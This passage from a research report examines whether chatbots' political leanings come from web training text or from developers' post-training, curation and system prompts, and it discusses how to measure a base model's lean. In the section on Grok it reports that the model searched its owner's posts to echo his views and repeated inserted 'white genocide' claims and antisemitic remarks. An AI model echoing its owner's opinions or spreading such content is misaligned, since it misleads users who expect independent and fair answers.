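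| GLM 4 (Zhipu) | −1.47 | −0.10 | +1.36 |
| Baichuan 2 (Baichuan) | −0.25 | +0.17 | +0.42 |
| Yi 1.5 (01.AI) | −0.47 | −0.72 | −0.25 |

Qwen's base version was statistically indistinguishable from neutral, but its chat version favoured China at odds of about 18 to 1. According to Bladon and Bent, Alibaba had pretrained the base model mainly on Chinese-language text. If pretraining text alone determined a model's position, we would expect the base model to favour China too.

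The three Western models all moved away from China, by between 0.72 and 2.04. Bladon and Bent count this as a move towards the developer's side, and so report that six of the seven developers' models shifted towards home. "Home" is a loose term here, because it means the Western bloc and the shift is measured only against China. Mistral's chat model disfavoured France when prompted in English (−1.46) and favoured it only when prompted in French (+0.45).

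An instruction to answer as neutrally as possible reduced Qwen's preference from +3.09 to +1.37 on the "more justifiably" question but didn't eliminate it. When the researchers replaced the real countries with invented ones, Qwen ranked the Chinese-sounding Zhaodong first and the English-sounding Bretherland last, while Mistral ranked Bretherland first. Qwen's preference therefore doesn't depend on facts about the real China.

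The preference was much weaker when Qwen had to give a sentence or two of reasoning before choosing. Its score fell to +0.84. Its written choices were almost exactly even because it tended to pick whichever country was listed second, so someone reading them would not have noticed an 18-to-1 preference.

The pattern across developers is also less secure than the Qwen result. If post-training were equally likely to push each model towards or away from its home side, a split at least as lopsided as six to one would occur one time in eight ($p = 0.125$). A test that also uses the size of the shifts gives $p = 0.032$, but the sample is still only seven models.

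Two of the six home-side shifts are doubtful. One is GLM's. Its base model's preferences among countries were more than twice as spread out as those of any other base model, and post-training narrowed that spread while widening it in the other models. Bladon and Bent suspect that GLM's base model had already been trained on instruction-style data. They exclude it from their claim that base models are nearly neutral, but its shift is still one of the six.

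The problem with Mistral's result is low answer coverage, the share of a model's next-token probability that falls on the answers a test allows. The other six base models put at least 99% of their probability on A or B, while Mistral's base model put 0.04% there and its chat model put 9% there in English. The score compares only the probabilities of A and B, so it leaves out everything else the model might have written. Without GLM and Mistral, the count is four developers out of five, and a split at least that lopsided would occur by chance more than a third of the time.

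The four Chinese developers' chat models have very different political positions, which also supports the case. The companies presumably drew on much of the same Chinese and English web text, although they haven't published their datasets. If the web determined a model's positions, these models should be more alike.

The same data also contain weak evidence of the web's influence. All seven base models favoured China slightly more in Chinese than in English, by between 0.06 and 0.81. This difference would make sense if Chinese-language text carries a pro-China slant into pretraining, as the state media experiment in the previous section suggests. The evidence is weak because Bladon and Bent had another language model, Claude, translate the stories, and a slanted translation would push all seven models the same way.

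This evidence is about countries, and the result doesn't necessarily carry over to left-right issues. A company may have strong reasons to care what its model says about its own government and none to care what it says about carbon taxes.

### Where the shift is smaller or different

*Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (Haller, Vamvas and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test that compares base and chat versions on more equal terms. The prompt contains 60 political questions with one Swiss member of parliament's answers, followed by a new question. The model only has to continue the pattern, which is what pretraining teaches it to do. The researchers repeated this for 192 members. They defined bias as the model's average probability of answering "yes" minus the share of members who had said yes.

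By this measure, post-training had a small or moderate effect on most questions. For Llama 3.1 70B, the average size of the bias over seven statements was 9.2 percentage points in the base model and 9.4 in the chat version. But the direction of the bias sometimes reversed. On the statement that a child is best off with one parent at home full-time, the base model overestimated agreement by 21.0 points and the chat version underestimated it by 26.5. Haller and colleagues found no consistent lean to the left or right in any model except GPT-3.5, whose bias was mostly liberal.

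This is the same Llama model that Aldahoul and colleagues saw move left. The most likely reason for the difference is that the two tests set different tasks. Aldahoul and colleagues told the model to answer as a US voter without specifying what kind, while Haller and colleagues showed it a particular politician's views and had it predict one more. A model can lean left by default and still describe a conservative's views accurately. If this explanation is right, post-training mainly changes what a model answers when the prompt doesn't specify whose views to give.

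That is how most people use a chatbot, so the result from Haller and colleagues limits the developer argument without refuting it.

Post-training also changes how often a model takes a side. In *Whose Side Are You On?*, Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) gave models posts by politicians from around the world and asked the models whether they supported the position in each post, opposed it, were neutral or weren't sure. Post-training raised the share of neutral answers from 0% to 11.4% in Llama 3.1 8B, from 5.1% to 16.2% in Qwen 2.5 14B, and from 3.1% to 22.1% in Gemma 3 12B. The study's comparison of base and chat models measured how consistent their answers were across prompts, not which way they leaned politically.

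In these figures, a base model near the centre takes a side almost every time, but the sides cancel out, so its position does not reflect moderate views. Aldahoul and colleagues found the same pattern in their voter survey, where the base models gave a near-even mix of liberal and conservative answers and were at least as inconsistent as the median voter. The chat versions were about as consistent as strong partisans. Together, the two studies suggest that post-training makes a model take sides less often but more predictably.

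### Locating a stage and identifying a cause

If a base model scores 0 on the carbon tax, its chat version scores +0.5, and both scores are accurate, then post-training raised this model's score on this test by 0.5. (Whether a base model's score can be accurate is discussed later.) A developer who wants to undo the change can start looking in post-training.

The base model's score already reflects the developer's curation of the pretraining text, so we can't attribute the 0 to the web and the 0.5 to the developer. A model labelled "base" may also not be a base model. *PoliticsBench* reports scores of 25.71 for a "Qwen Base" and 26.10 for its instruction-tuned counterpart, but another of its tables names the models A22B and A22B-2507, which look like successive releases of the same assistant. If they are, their similar scores aren't evidence that post-training does nothing.

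The text may even be the source of a position that appears only after post-training. Rozado raises this possibility and says that his results can neither support nor reject it. Suppose a base model can write in several styles. If it uses style $k$ for a share $p_k$ of its answers, and the answers in that style have an average stance of $s_k$, then its overall score is

$$s = \sum_k p_k s_k$$

Suppose 40% of a model's answers about the carbon tax sound like a policy briefing and average +0.6, because people who write briefings tend to hold that view. The other 60% sound like comments under a news story and average −0.4. The model's overall score is $0.4 \times 0.6 - 0.6 \times 0.4 = 0$. The developer then trains the model to write like a briefing 90% of the time, using examples about spreadsheets and cooking. The score becomes $0.9 \times 0.6 - 0.1 \times 0.4 = +0.5$, although none of those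 examples were political.

Both critics from the start of the report are right in this story. Without the developer's preference for briefings, the score would have stayed at 0, and if the briefings on the web had opposed the tax, the same training would have moved the score the other way. Comparing one base model with its chat version can't show whether a shift arose this way or from training on openly political answers. To find out, researchers would have to apply the same post-training to base models trained on different text, or different post-training to the same base model.

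The comparison also treats post-training as a single step, although the example answers, the preference labels or the safety training could each have moved the score. Bladon and Bent say developers disclose too little for them to separate the effects of these stages, and suggest using models like Olmo, whose makers publish a checkpoint after each one.

A shift also doesn't show whether anyone intended it. Between them, two of the studies above found that the same round of post-training at Alibaba moved Qwen 2.5 7B towards China in international disputes and towards strong Democrats on American domestic policy. A Chinese company might want the first shift, but it is hard to see why it would want the second. Bladon and Bent accept that even the first could be a side effect of training the model to be helpful and harmless.

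Rozado warns against reading his results as evidence that companies deliberately inject politics into their models. He suggests that the political lean may be an unintended by-product of the instructions given to annotators, or of cultural norms that nobody involved thought of as political. He also considers whether other models picked up the lean from training on ChatGPT's answers, but doubts that all their developers used enough of those answers. A difference between two test scores is not evidence of what a company intended, though its announcement that it has changed its model's politics is some evidence.

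## The case that the question needs to be split

The third view is that the question has no single answer because it combines several questions. The evidence so far fits this view. Post-training explains much more of the final position for Qwen than for Llama, whose base model already leaned left. In the RefinedWeb corpus, documents lean heavily towards environmental protection but divide almost evenly on migration. The web could therefore explain a model's views on the environment much better than its views on migration.

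The terms of the debate are also unclear. We can't say how far a developer moved a model away from the web without knowing what the web was like before the developer selected from it. Whether a model reflects its developers' values also depends on whether accidental effects count.

### No uncurated web

A crawl is already a selection, which depends on the links between sites and on which owners block crawlers. If the web means everything that anyone has put online, nobody has a copy of it. Anyone who did would still have to decide whether a page that changed ten times counts once or ten times, and whether a forum that requires a login counts at all.

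Leaving the text unfiltered is also a choice. A developer who keeps every copy of a syndicated column gets a different mix of views from one who keeps a single copy. Weighting pages by readership would produce a third mix, and none of the three is more natural than the others.

The choice of baseline can reverse the answer. Suppose positive stance scores indicate support for a carbon tax. A crawl that favours well-connected domains scores +0.2, a crawl that takes the same number of pages from every site scores −0.1, and a developer's finished training set scores +0.1. The developer has tilted the text against the tax if the baseline is the first crawl, but towards it if the baseline is the second.

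A neutral model is no easier to define than a neutral web. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* calls true neutrality "an unattainable objective". It cites Stanford researchers who point out that training data always contain some bias and that a moderate position is still a political position.

The political effect of a developer's data choices also depends on what text is available. Suppose a developer adds more Chinese text so that its model will write better Chinese. The effect on the model's politics depends on what people have published in Chinese, which includes a great deal of government-scripted news, as Waight and colleagues found. If China had a free press, the same decision would have a different effect.

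### Fixing a baseline by convention

One reply is that many useful measurements start from an arbitrary zero. Surveyors measure heights from an agreed sea level, and they could have chosen a different one. Researchers could likewise agree on a baseline, such as the English pages of one Common Crawl snapshot with exact duplicates removed. Subtracting the baseline's stance score from a training set's score would then show how far the training set is from the baseline. Anyone who prefers a different baseline could repeat the calculation with that one.

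A comparison between two developers doesn't depend on the baseline at all. If their training sets score $s_A$ and $s_B$, and the baseline scores $b$, then

$$(s_A-b)-(s_B-b)=s_A-s_B$$

If the same web crawl scores +0.3 on the carbon tax after one developer's filter and +0.1 after another's, the filters' effects differ by 0.2 wherever the zero point is set.

This reply works for researchers, who can state their convention before they measure. It does less to settle the public argument, because people who blame the internet or the company rarely have a particular snapshot in mind. Meta, for example, blames the training data available on the internet without saying which selection of the internet it means.

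The convention for a model's answers could be public opinion. Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, argues in Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* that contested political questions have no "ground truth" to measure bias against. He and two colleagues instead showed chatbots' answers to a representative sample of Americans and asked whether each answer was slanted, and which way. On average, the respondents saw a left-wing slant in every major model except Gemini. Republicans saw more of it than Democrats did, but Democrats also saw it in three of the five models for which Hall gives results by party. This baseline would shift if American opinion did. It also measures only how slanted an answer seems to people, so it can't show where the slant came from.

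### What "reflecting the developers' values" can mean

Imagine three developers whose models all score +0.4 on support for the carbon tax. The first wanted this result, so it removed articles opposing the tax from the training data. The second applied a quality filter to get better prose, saw that the filter had raised the model's score from +0.1 to +0.4, and released the model anyway. The third used the same filter and never checked whether it changed the score.

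All three models reflect their developers' values in some sense. In the first case, the developer intended the shift. In the second, the developer foresaw and accepted it, which suggests that they cared more about good prose than political balance. In the third, the developer made a choice for another reason and didn't notice the shift it caused. That shift reflects the developer's ideas about good writing, and perhaps a lack of interest in checking, but not necessarily any opinion about carbon taxes.

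The second and third developers' models could be identical, so we couldn't distinguish these cases by testing the models. We would need evidence of what the developers wrote in their instructions, what they measured before release and what they changed afterwards.

A side effect can also become an accepted one without any change to the model. For years, researchers have published audits that find a left lean, and a developer that has read them and keeps the same recipe can no longer claim to be unaware of it.

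### Whose judgment the labels carry

With preference data, developers rely on other people's judgment, so there is a further question of whose values the labels contain. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles that annotators can have. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is training on preference labels by way of a reward model.)

In the first role, annotators apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to label. An annotator comparing two answers about the carbon tax should pick the one the company would pick. The company can test annotators against its own labels, drop those who disagree too often and overrule any label it thinks is wrong. If this works, the values in the labels are the company's. OpenAI described its 2022 InstructGPT models this way, writing that "we are aligning to our preferences". When choosing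 annotators, its researchers marked down applicants who agreed with the researchers' own labels less than 75% of the time.

In the second role, annotators supply evidence. They might know whether an answer gets a country's carbon tax rate right, or their reactions might show what the public finds offensive. For factual questions, the company should choose people with relevant knowledge, and ideally their politics don't affect the labels. To find out what the public thinks, it needs a representative group, and the labels reflect the community's values to the extent that the sample represents it. Coyne puts Anthropic's early work in this category. Anthropic mostly let its workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, and it didn't filter them for agreement with its researchers. But it did discuss hard cases with them in a Slack channel, which reintroduced some of the company's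 judgment.

In the third role, annotators have authority of their own, like a small legislature whose decisions the company should follow even when it disagrees. Coyne thinks they can have this authority only if they are a random or representative sample of the population and the company has agreed to follow their decisions. The labels would then reflect the public's values, or at least those of whichever public the company sampled. A company can't consistently give annotators this authority and also remove the ones who disagree with it.

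Coyne recommends the third role for deciding whether a chatbot should take a stance on a political controversy, because reasonable people disagree and the decision affects everyone. This would make the source of the values easier to identify, but the designers would still have a lot of influence. They would write the questions, decide how to combine the votes and choose which country to sample.

In practice the roles are often unclear. OpenAI told its InstructGPT annotators to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". An annotator could read that as a request for the company's view, the public's or their own. Different annotators may have read it differently, in which case the labels would mix these views in a way nobody chose. Coyne also warns that a company can present its annotators as independent while keeping control of their judgments, and so seem less responsible for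 the result than it is.

Preference labels still carry someone's values when an AI produces them instead of human annotators. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, people write a list of principles and a language model judges which answer follows them better. The principles reflect the designers' judgment, but the labelling model's understanding of a word like "harmful" comes largely from its pretraining text, as Coyne notes. The web can therefore influence a model's politics through the preference labels, even though the developer appears to control that stage entirely.

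### What OpenAI and Anthropic say they want

The companies' documents are evidence of what they intended. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) opens with the aim that ChatGPT "shouldn't have political bias in any direction". Its test has about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, with wording that ranges from charged liberal to charged conservative. GPT-5 grades each answer from 0 to 1 for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, giving political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully than another, and refusing without good reason.

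The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower (less biased) than earlier models, whose worst scores were 0.107 for GPT-4o and 0.138 for o3. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers show signs of political bias. That figure is less informative than it seems because few of ChatGPT's answers have anything to do with politics.

The scores don't distinguish left from right, so a low score doesn't show that a model is centrist, and a fall doesn't show which way the model moved. The only sign of direction is that emotionally charged liberal questions reduced the models' objectivity more than charged conservative ones did. OpenAI knew this and said it was working on it. If we take the company at its word, by then it knew about any lean in that model and accepted it for the time being without wanting it.

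Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) reports that since early 2024 the company has used reinforcement learning to reward Claude for answers that fit a list of written character traits. One trait is that Claude tries to answer so that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal. Another is that it acknowledges "the importance of traditional values and institutions" alongside more progressive views. Anthropic is openly curating Claude's politics through these traits, with the stated aim of balance.

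To measure the result, Anthropic gave six models 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. A pair might consist of one request to argue for a policy and another to argue against it. Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to judge whether each model had helped equally well with both requests.

| Model | Even-handed pairs |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
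| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

Anthropic didn't compare Claude with a version trained without the character traits, so we can't tell from the scores what effect the traits had. The Claude models also ran with a system prompt (instructions a chatbot receives before every conversation) that asked for even-handedness, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one. Llama 4 scored low even though Meta had announced that it was making the model more balanced. But Meta counted strongly slanted answers, and a model can avoid those and still help one side more than the other.

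Hall objects that both companies used their own models as judges, which may share the biases they are supposed to detect. Anthropic partly addressed this by repeating some of the grading with GPT-5, which agreed with Claude on even-handedness 92% of the time. But Hall and his colleagues found that language models' ratings of slant often differ from those of ordinary Americans, and two models that agree with each other may both differ from the public.

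Both documents count against the idea that these companies set out to make their chatbots left-wing. But the companies have customers in both parties and would probably publish much the same statements whatever their staff believed. A policy of neutrality also requires political judgments. Anthropic's traits for Claude include not taking sides on issues where "reasonable people can disagree", and someone has to decide which issues those are.

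### Attempts to move a chatbot to the right

The clearest evidence that a developer intended a political shift comes from xAI. In June 2025, Grok told a user on X that right-wing violence in America "tends to be more deadly", and another user complained. Elon Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it. In July, Fortune (2025) reported that Grok's system prompt had new instructions to assume that some information from the media is biased.

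According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, the New York Times put 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, to Grok under the system prompts that xAI had used on different dates. Under the May prompt, Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Under a July prompt that told it to be "politically incorrect", it said that data suggested the left.

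By July 11, more than half of Grok's answers had moved to the right, mainly on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to a passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). After Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks in early July, xAI's next update moved its answers sharply left for a few days, according to heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"*.

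xAI also sells businesses a version without these instructions, and its answers to the same questions were much more neutral, close to those of ChatGPT and Gemini. This is good evidence that the system prompts caused the slant, and Musk's complaints leave little doubt that xAI intended at least the general direction. But a system prompt isn't training data. It changes what a finished model writes while the web text and the curation stay as they were. The Times's test therefore shows that a developer can move a chatbot's politics on purpose, but it isn't evidence about data choices. Stanford researchers made a similar point from the other direction: Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that a small change to the prompt made many models seem more neutral to users.

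Brookings thinks fine-tuning is the more likely cause of Grok's shift. It cites Musk's response when Grok named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Musk disliked the answer, promised to fix it "in the morning", and released a version the next day that named low birth rates instead. A change that fast looks more like an edited prompt than a retrained model, though xAI could have done both.

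The Decoder's *Elon Musk wants to rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge* describes Musk's proposal to have Grok rewrite its own training text, "adding missing information and deleting errors", and then to retrain the model on the result. He also asked X users for facts that were "politically incorrect" but true. Rewriting the training text this way would be deliberate curation on a very large scale. The announcement shows what Musk wanted, but not whether xAI did it or what effect it had.

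Later tests of Grok's politics gave conflicting results. Brookings found that it had moved noticeably right on the Political Compass, but a Pew Research Center quiz classified it as an "establishment liberal". In Hall's survey from late summer 2025, Americans rated Grok the most left-slanted model. The researchers used different measures and may also have tested different versions of Grok, with or without xAI's system prompt. Although Musk's intentions are unusually well documented, they would have been a poor guide to some of these results.

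Some of Grok's behaviour also seems to have surprised xAI. When users asked Grok 4 what it thought about a controversial topic, it sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering. xAI said the model had inferred that it should match the views of the company or its owner (The Decoder, *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views*, 2025). xAI then added an instruction that answers "must stem from your independent analysis" (quoted in Willison, 2025). If that explanation is true, Grok repeated its owner's opinions without xAI planning it, though anyone who saw only the answers would probably have assumed the behaviour was deliberate.

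A deliberate change to a model may not be the company's decision. In May 2025, an xAI employee acting alone added a warning about "white genocide" in South Africa to the system prompt, and Grok repeated it in public until xAI removed it. Published prompts are also an incomplete record of what a company intended. xAI blamed Grok's antisemitic posts partly on an instruction not to be afraid of offending politically correct people, but Willison, a software developer, found no such instruction in the prompts xAI had published.

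Two smaller conservative companies had opposite results. Brookings tested Arya, a chatbot from the social network Gab, which gave conservative answers to almost every question and landed at the far right of Pew's scale, though its answers to 42.5% of the questions varied between repeats. Truth Social's chatbot, which runs on technology from another company, Perplexity, cited only a handful of conservative-leaning outlets, yet its answers put it on the left in both quizzes. Truth Social seems to have changed which sources the chatbot cites without changing the positions it takes.

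### Government rules

Governments have also started to regulate chatbots' politics. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), that allows federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Under the second, developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's answers unless the user asked for them or can easily find out about them.

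The word "intentionally" limits that rule to the first of the three senses above. If a model leans left because the web does, or because of a filter that nobody checked for political effects, its developer hasn't broken the rule. The order also lets companies comply by disclosing documents such as the system prompt and test results. The order's idea of neutrality is a contested convention. It lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts that make a model ideological, but many social scientists regard both as subjects for research.

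The White House budget office explained in December 2025 how agencies should apply the order. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) tells them to ask sellers for at least a usage policy, a summary document about the model, guidance for users and a way to report biased answers. Agencies that want more can ask about system prompts, bias tests, training done outside the United States and changes made to comply with another government's rules. The list doesn't include the mix of political views in the training text or who labelled the answers, so an agency could receive everything on it and still not know whether a political lean came from the web or from curation.

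Departments have since put this into practice. The Department of Energy (2026) passed the requirements on to its buyers in May, and the Pentagon issued its own guidance in October (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). The General Services Administration, which manages purchasing for much of the government, issued AI contract rules the same month (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) summarises a mid-year draft that required sellers to ensure that a model is "developed and monitored" in line with the two principles. Monitoring could reveal slants that nobody intended, so a requirement like this might cover more than the order's own wording does.

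EPIC, a privacy group, and its coalition partners objected that the draft left "ideological neutrality" undefined and let the government judge compliance with its own tests. They warned that developers might adjust their models to suit whichever administration is in power. There was little sign of this in late 2025, when Brookings found that the mainstream chatbots other than Grok had not moved meaningfully to the right. But Brookings ran its tests before most of the new contract terms were introduced, so the results can't show the terms' effect.

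China regulates political content much more directly. Its 2023 measures on generative AI require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values", and also cover the choice and labelling of training data. A developer that follows such a rule shifts its model knowingly, but the values are the state's, and perhaps no one at the company shares them. The rules alone can't explain the pro-China preference that Bladon and Bent found in Alibaba's Qwen, because the chat models of three other Chinese developers showed no similar preference.

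## Whether a base model's political position can be measured

Base models are hard to test for political lean because they haven't learned to answer questions. Given a survey question, a base model may choose whichever option comes first, agree with everything, or write another survey question. A score near zero may therefore mean that the model has no lean, or that it has one the test missed. The score supports the case for the developers' role only if the model has no lean. If the test missed one, post-training may only have made the model express an existing lean more reliably.

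### How a test can shrink a lean

Take a test in which every question has a left-wing answer, worth +1, and a right-wing answer, worth −1. Two models have the same true lean of 0.5, so when the content of a question decides their answer, they choose the left-wing option 75% of the time. The chat model's answer follows the content 95% of the time. The base model's answer follows it only 20% of the time. Otherwise both pick at random. A model's expected score is

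$$cs+(1-c)n$$

where $c$ is the share of answers that follow the content, $s$ is the true lean, and $n$ is the average score of the answers that ignore the content. Random picks average zero, so the base model scores $0.20 \times 0.5 = 0.10$ and the chat model scores $0.95 \times 0.5 = 0.475$. A researcher who compares the two will credit post-training with a shift of 0.375, although the lean never changed.

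Statisticians call this attenuation. Many studies ask each question with the options in both orders and average the results, which stops a preference for the first option from affecting $n$. But averaging doesn't change $c$, so the base model still scores 0.10.

Asking each question in both orders shows how often a model repeats its answer. If a share $c$ of its answers depend on the content and the rest are coin flips, the model repeats itself at a rate of $(1+c^2)/2$. That rate is 95% for the chat model and 52% for the base model, which is barely better than chance. Researchers can use the rate to work out $c$, then divide the score by $c$ to recover the true lean. However, the division also multiplies the sampling error, by five for the base model. With 100 questions, the corrected scores would be about 0.5 ± 1.0 for the base model and 0.5 ± 0.2 for the chat model (95% intervals), so researchers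 couldn't tell whether the base model leaned left, right or neither way.

Attenuation shrinks a lean without reversing it. The Qwen 2.5 base model that Aldahoul and colleagues tested scored slightly on the Republican side, and its chat version scored well on the Democratic side. Attenuation alone can't explain that difference unless random answers score as Republican on their scale.

Shrinking every score toward neutral by the same proportion leaves a correlation unchanged. This might explain why the Olmo 3 base model's positions matched its training data so closely while other teams' base models looked neutral.

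### Questionnaires with fixed answers

Most audits use questionnaires in which the model must choose from a list of answers. In early 2026, for instance, researchers in Denmark gave several leading chatbots statements from the tests that Danish voters use to compare candidates (University of Copenhagen, *Researchers*, 2026).

The Political Compass Test, the most common choice, has 62 statements. Its makers don't publish their scoring formula, so Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, used their own. Answers run from +2 for strong agreement to −2 for strong disagreement, with the sign flipped when agreeing is the left-wing answer. They counted 36 statements on which agreeing is right-wing, 20 on which it is left-wing, and six with no political direction. A model that answers "agree" to everything therefore averages

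$$\frac{36-20}{62}\approx +0.26$$

which is right of centre, though the model has expressed no political view. If post-training only cured a base model of this habit, the test would record a move to the left.

The order of the options can matter even more. Labat, Ollion and Yvon (2026), in *Polyglots or Multitudes?*, put ten questions from the European Values Study to more than thirty open models. Each question had five possible answers, such as "agree strongly" or "neither agree nor disagree". The researchers combined all 120 orders of the answers with eight languages, letter or number labels, and three prompt endings, which made 5,760 versions of every question. They measured consistency as the share of versions that produced the model's most common answer, which would be 20% if the model answered at random.

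| Model | Base | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 27.6% | 62.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 40.0% | 55.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 35.7% | 42.3% |
| Mistral Nemo | 30.4% | 40.5% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 20.9% | 25.1% |

The order of the answer options explains much of the base models' inconsistency. Labat and colleagues grouped the answers into agree, neutral and disagree, then calculated how much of the uncertainty about an answer disappears once the order is known. Knowing the order removed 0.93 of 1.47 bits (63%) for the Llama base model and 0.20 of 0.87 bits (23%) for the chat version. The language of the question affected the chat version's answers more than the base model's, so some of the chat version's inconsistency may be a real difference in position between languages.

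Lerner and Yvon (2026), in *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, say this result shows that surveys can't assess the bias of base models. Labat and colleagues don't make a claim that strong, and their numbers don't quite support it. The largest Qwen base model was about as consistent as Mistral's chat model, and Gemma's chat model was less consistent than most of the base models in the table. The ten questions were all about work or family, and the researchers didn't test different wordings. Still, we can learn very little about the politics of a model like the Llama base model from a neutral score.

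In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) gave the test to four small chat models, using ten differently worded prompts and several settings for generating text. They used analysis of variance, which compares the differences between groups of scores with the variation inside each group, and found that the settings had little effect. The prompt strongly affected the economic scores and affected the social scores less consistently.

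The team also trained each model further on eight datasets, four with political content and four without. Both kinds shifted the scores, and Mistral's changed significantly after all eight. A shift after post-training therefore doesn't have to come from political examples.

Kamal and colleagues go further and say that the political content of the data made no difference. Their evidence is a count of statistically significant shifts, which ignores the size of the shifts. For one pair of datasets, for example, the shift in Gemma's social score was marginally significant after training on the neutral text ($p = 0.04$) and highly significant after training on the political text ($p < 10^{-13}$). They also had to drop 187 of 2,880 planned tests because a model failed to answer some of the statements, and the remaining models may not be typical. The study's "base" models had already been post-trained,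 so it provides no direct evidence about base models in the sense used here.

### Probabilities of the allowed answers

For disputes between countries, Bladon and Bent used the log-odds score $\log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$, where $A$ and $B$ are the two allowed answers. This score detects preferences too weak to change the model's choice, but it doesn't measure answer coverage, $P(A)+P(B)$. A model that gives the two answers probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 scores 1.10, and so does a model that gives them 0.0003 and 0.0001. The second model would almost certainly write something else, and its score may reflect only which letter is more common in ordinary text.

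High coverage doesn't prevent attenuation. A base model can put 99% of its probability on "A" or "B" and still choose between them by the order in which they're listed. In the example above, the base model would choose the left-wing answer with a probability of 0.55 and the chat model with a probability of about 0.74. Their log-odds would be 0.20 and 1.03, even though the two models have the same political lean.

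The Swiss questionnaire test by Haller and colleagues shows why a base model needs answered examples in the prompt. When they asked the base version of Llama 3.1 8B a question without examples, its most likely next word was neither "yes" nor "no". They also wrote 50 paraphrases of each test question and found that the examples made the answers more stable.

The base models' answers often did not depend on what the questions were about. The base version of an early OLMo model answered "no" all 1,222 times. Its bias score was −70 points on redistribution and −52 on the free market, which would mean that it rejected both. Because the model answered "no" every time, these scores should not be interpreted as a political position.

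The Llama 3.1 70B result is harder to interpret. The base version's average bias was 9.2 points, almost the same as the chat version's, but this may not mean that post-training changed little, because the base version predicted individual politicians' answers poorly. It was correct 54.5% of the time, compared with 83.9% for the chat version, and always guessing the more common answer would have scored 61.6%. Its probability of "yes" also stayed close to 55%, with a standard deviation of 9 points, compared with 41 points for the chat version.

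The politicians were fairly evenly split on five of the seven statements, so a model that says "yes" about half the time will show little bias on those five, whatever its politics. Haller and colleagues point out that a random model can be unbiased by their measure. The Llama base model's small bias is therefore weak evidence that it had no political lean, and equally weak evidence that post-training did not change its lean.

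### Free text and survey distributions

Another approach is to have a model write freely and then classify its texts. This suits a base model better, because it can continue the first line of an article about a carbon tax without knowing how to fill in a form. The texts can be scored with the same formula as training documents, $(S-O)/(S+O)$, where $S$ and $O$ are now the numbers of the model's own texts for and against a policy. Lerner and Yvon mention a test of this kind in which chat models wrote about debated issues and took positions close to those of US Democrats.

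Researchers have to vary the opening line widely because it also sets the style of the continuation. Any competent model would continue "Economists agree that a carbon tax" differently from "They want to tax us again". Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, suggest checking whether answers agree across paraphrases, related questions, translations, and multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same question. If a model supports the tax in one format and opposes it in another, averaging the two answers hides the disagreement.

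Coverage matters here too. Suppose a base model writes 1,000 continuations, of which five support the tax, three oppose it and the rest go off topic. Its score of +0.25 is then based on only eight texts.

Classifier errors can also make a model's political lean look smaller than it is. If a classifier mistakes support for opposition, and opposition for support, at a rate $e$, the measured score is the true score multiplied by $1-2e$. A base model's texts are probably harder to classify than a chat model's because they are less orderly. If the error rate were 20% for the base model and 5% for the chat model, and both had a true score of 0.5, the base model would score 0.30 and the chat model 0.45.

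Classifier errors that favour one side can make a model appear to lean when it doesn't. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, found that language models often labelled neutral news articles as left-leaning. The models recognised 19.2% of far-left articles and only 2.0% of far-right ones. Anyone using such a model as the classifier needs to compare its labels with human ones, separately for the base and chat texts.

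Researchers can also compare a model's answers with those of real voters. They often use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one set of answers into another. For a question with $K$ ordered options, it is

$$\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\left|F_M(k)-F_G(k)\right|$$

where $F_M(k)$ is the share of the model's answers that fall on the first $k$ options, and $F_G(k)$ is the same for a group of voters.

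Suppose 60% of Democrats support a carbon tax, 20% are neutral and 20% oppose it, and Republicans have the opposite split. A chat model that always supports the tax is at a distance of 0.3 from the Democrats and 0.7 from the Republicans. A base model that picks among the three answers at random is at a distance of 0.2 from both. The random model looks balanced, and it is closer to the Democrats than the model that always takes their majority's side. Because real groups of voters disagree among themselves, this measure can make random answers look like moderate ones.

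### The perplexity of party texts

Lerner and Yvon avoid questions altogether. They give a model text by different political parties and measure how well it predicts each one. For a text $t$ of $L$ tokens, the perplexity is

$$2^{-\frac{1}{L}\log_2 P(t)}$$

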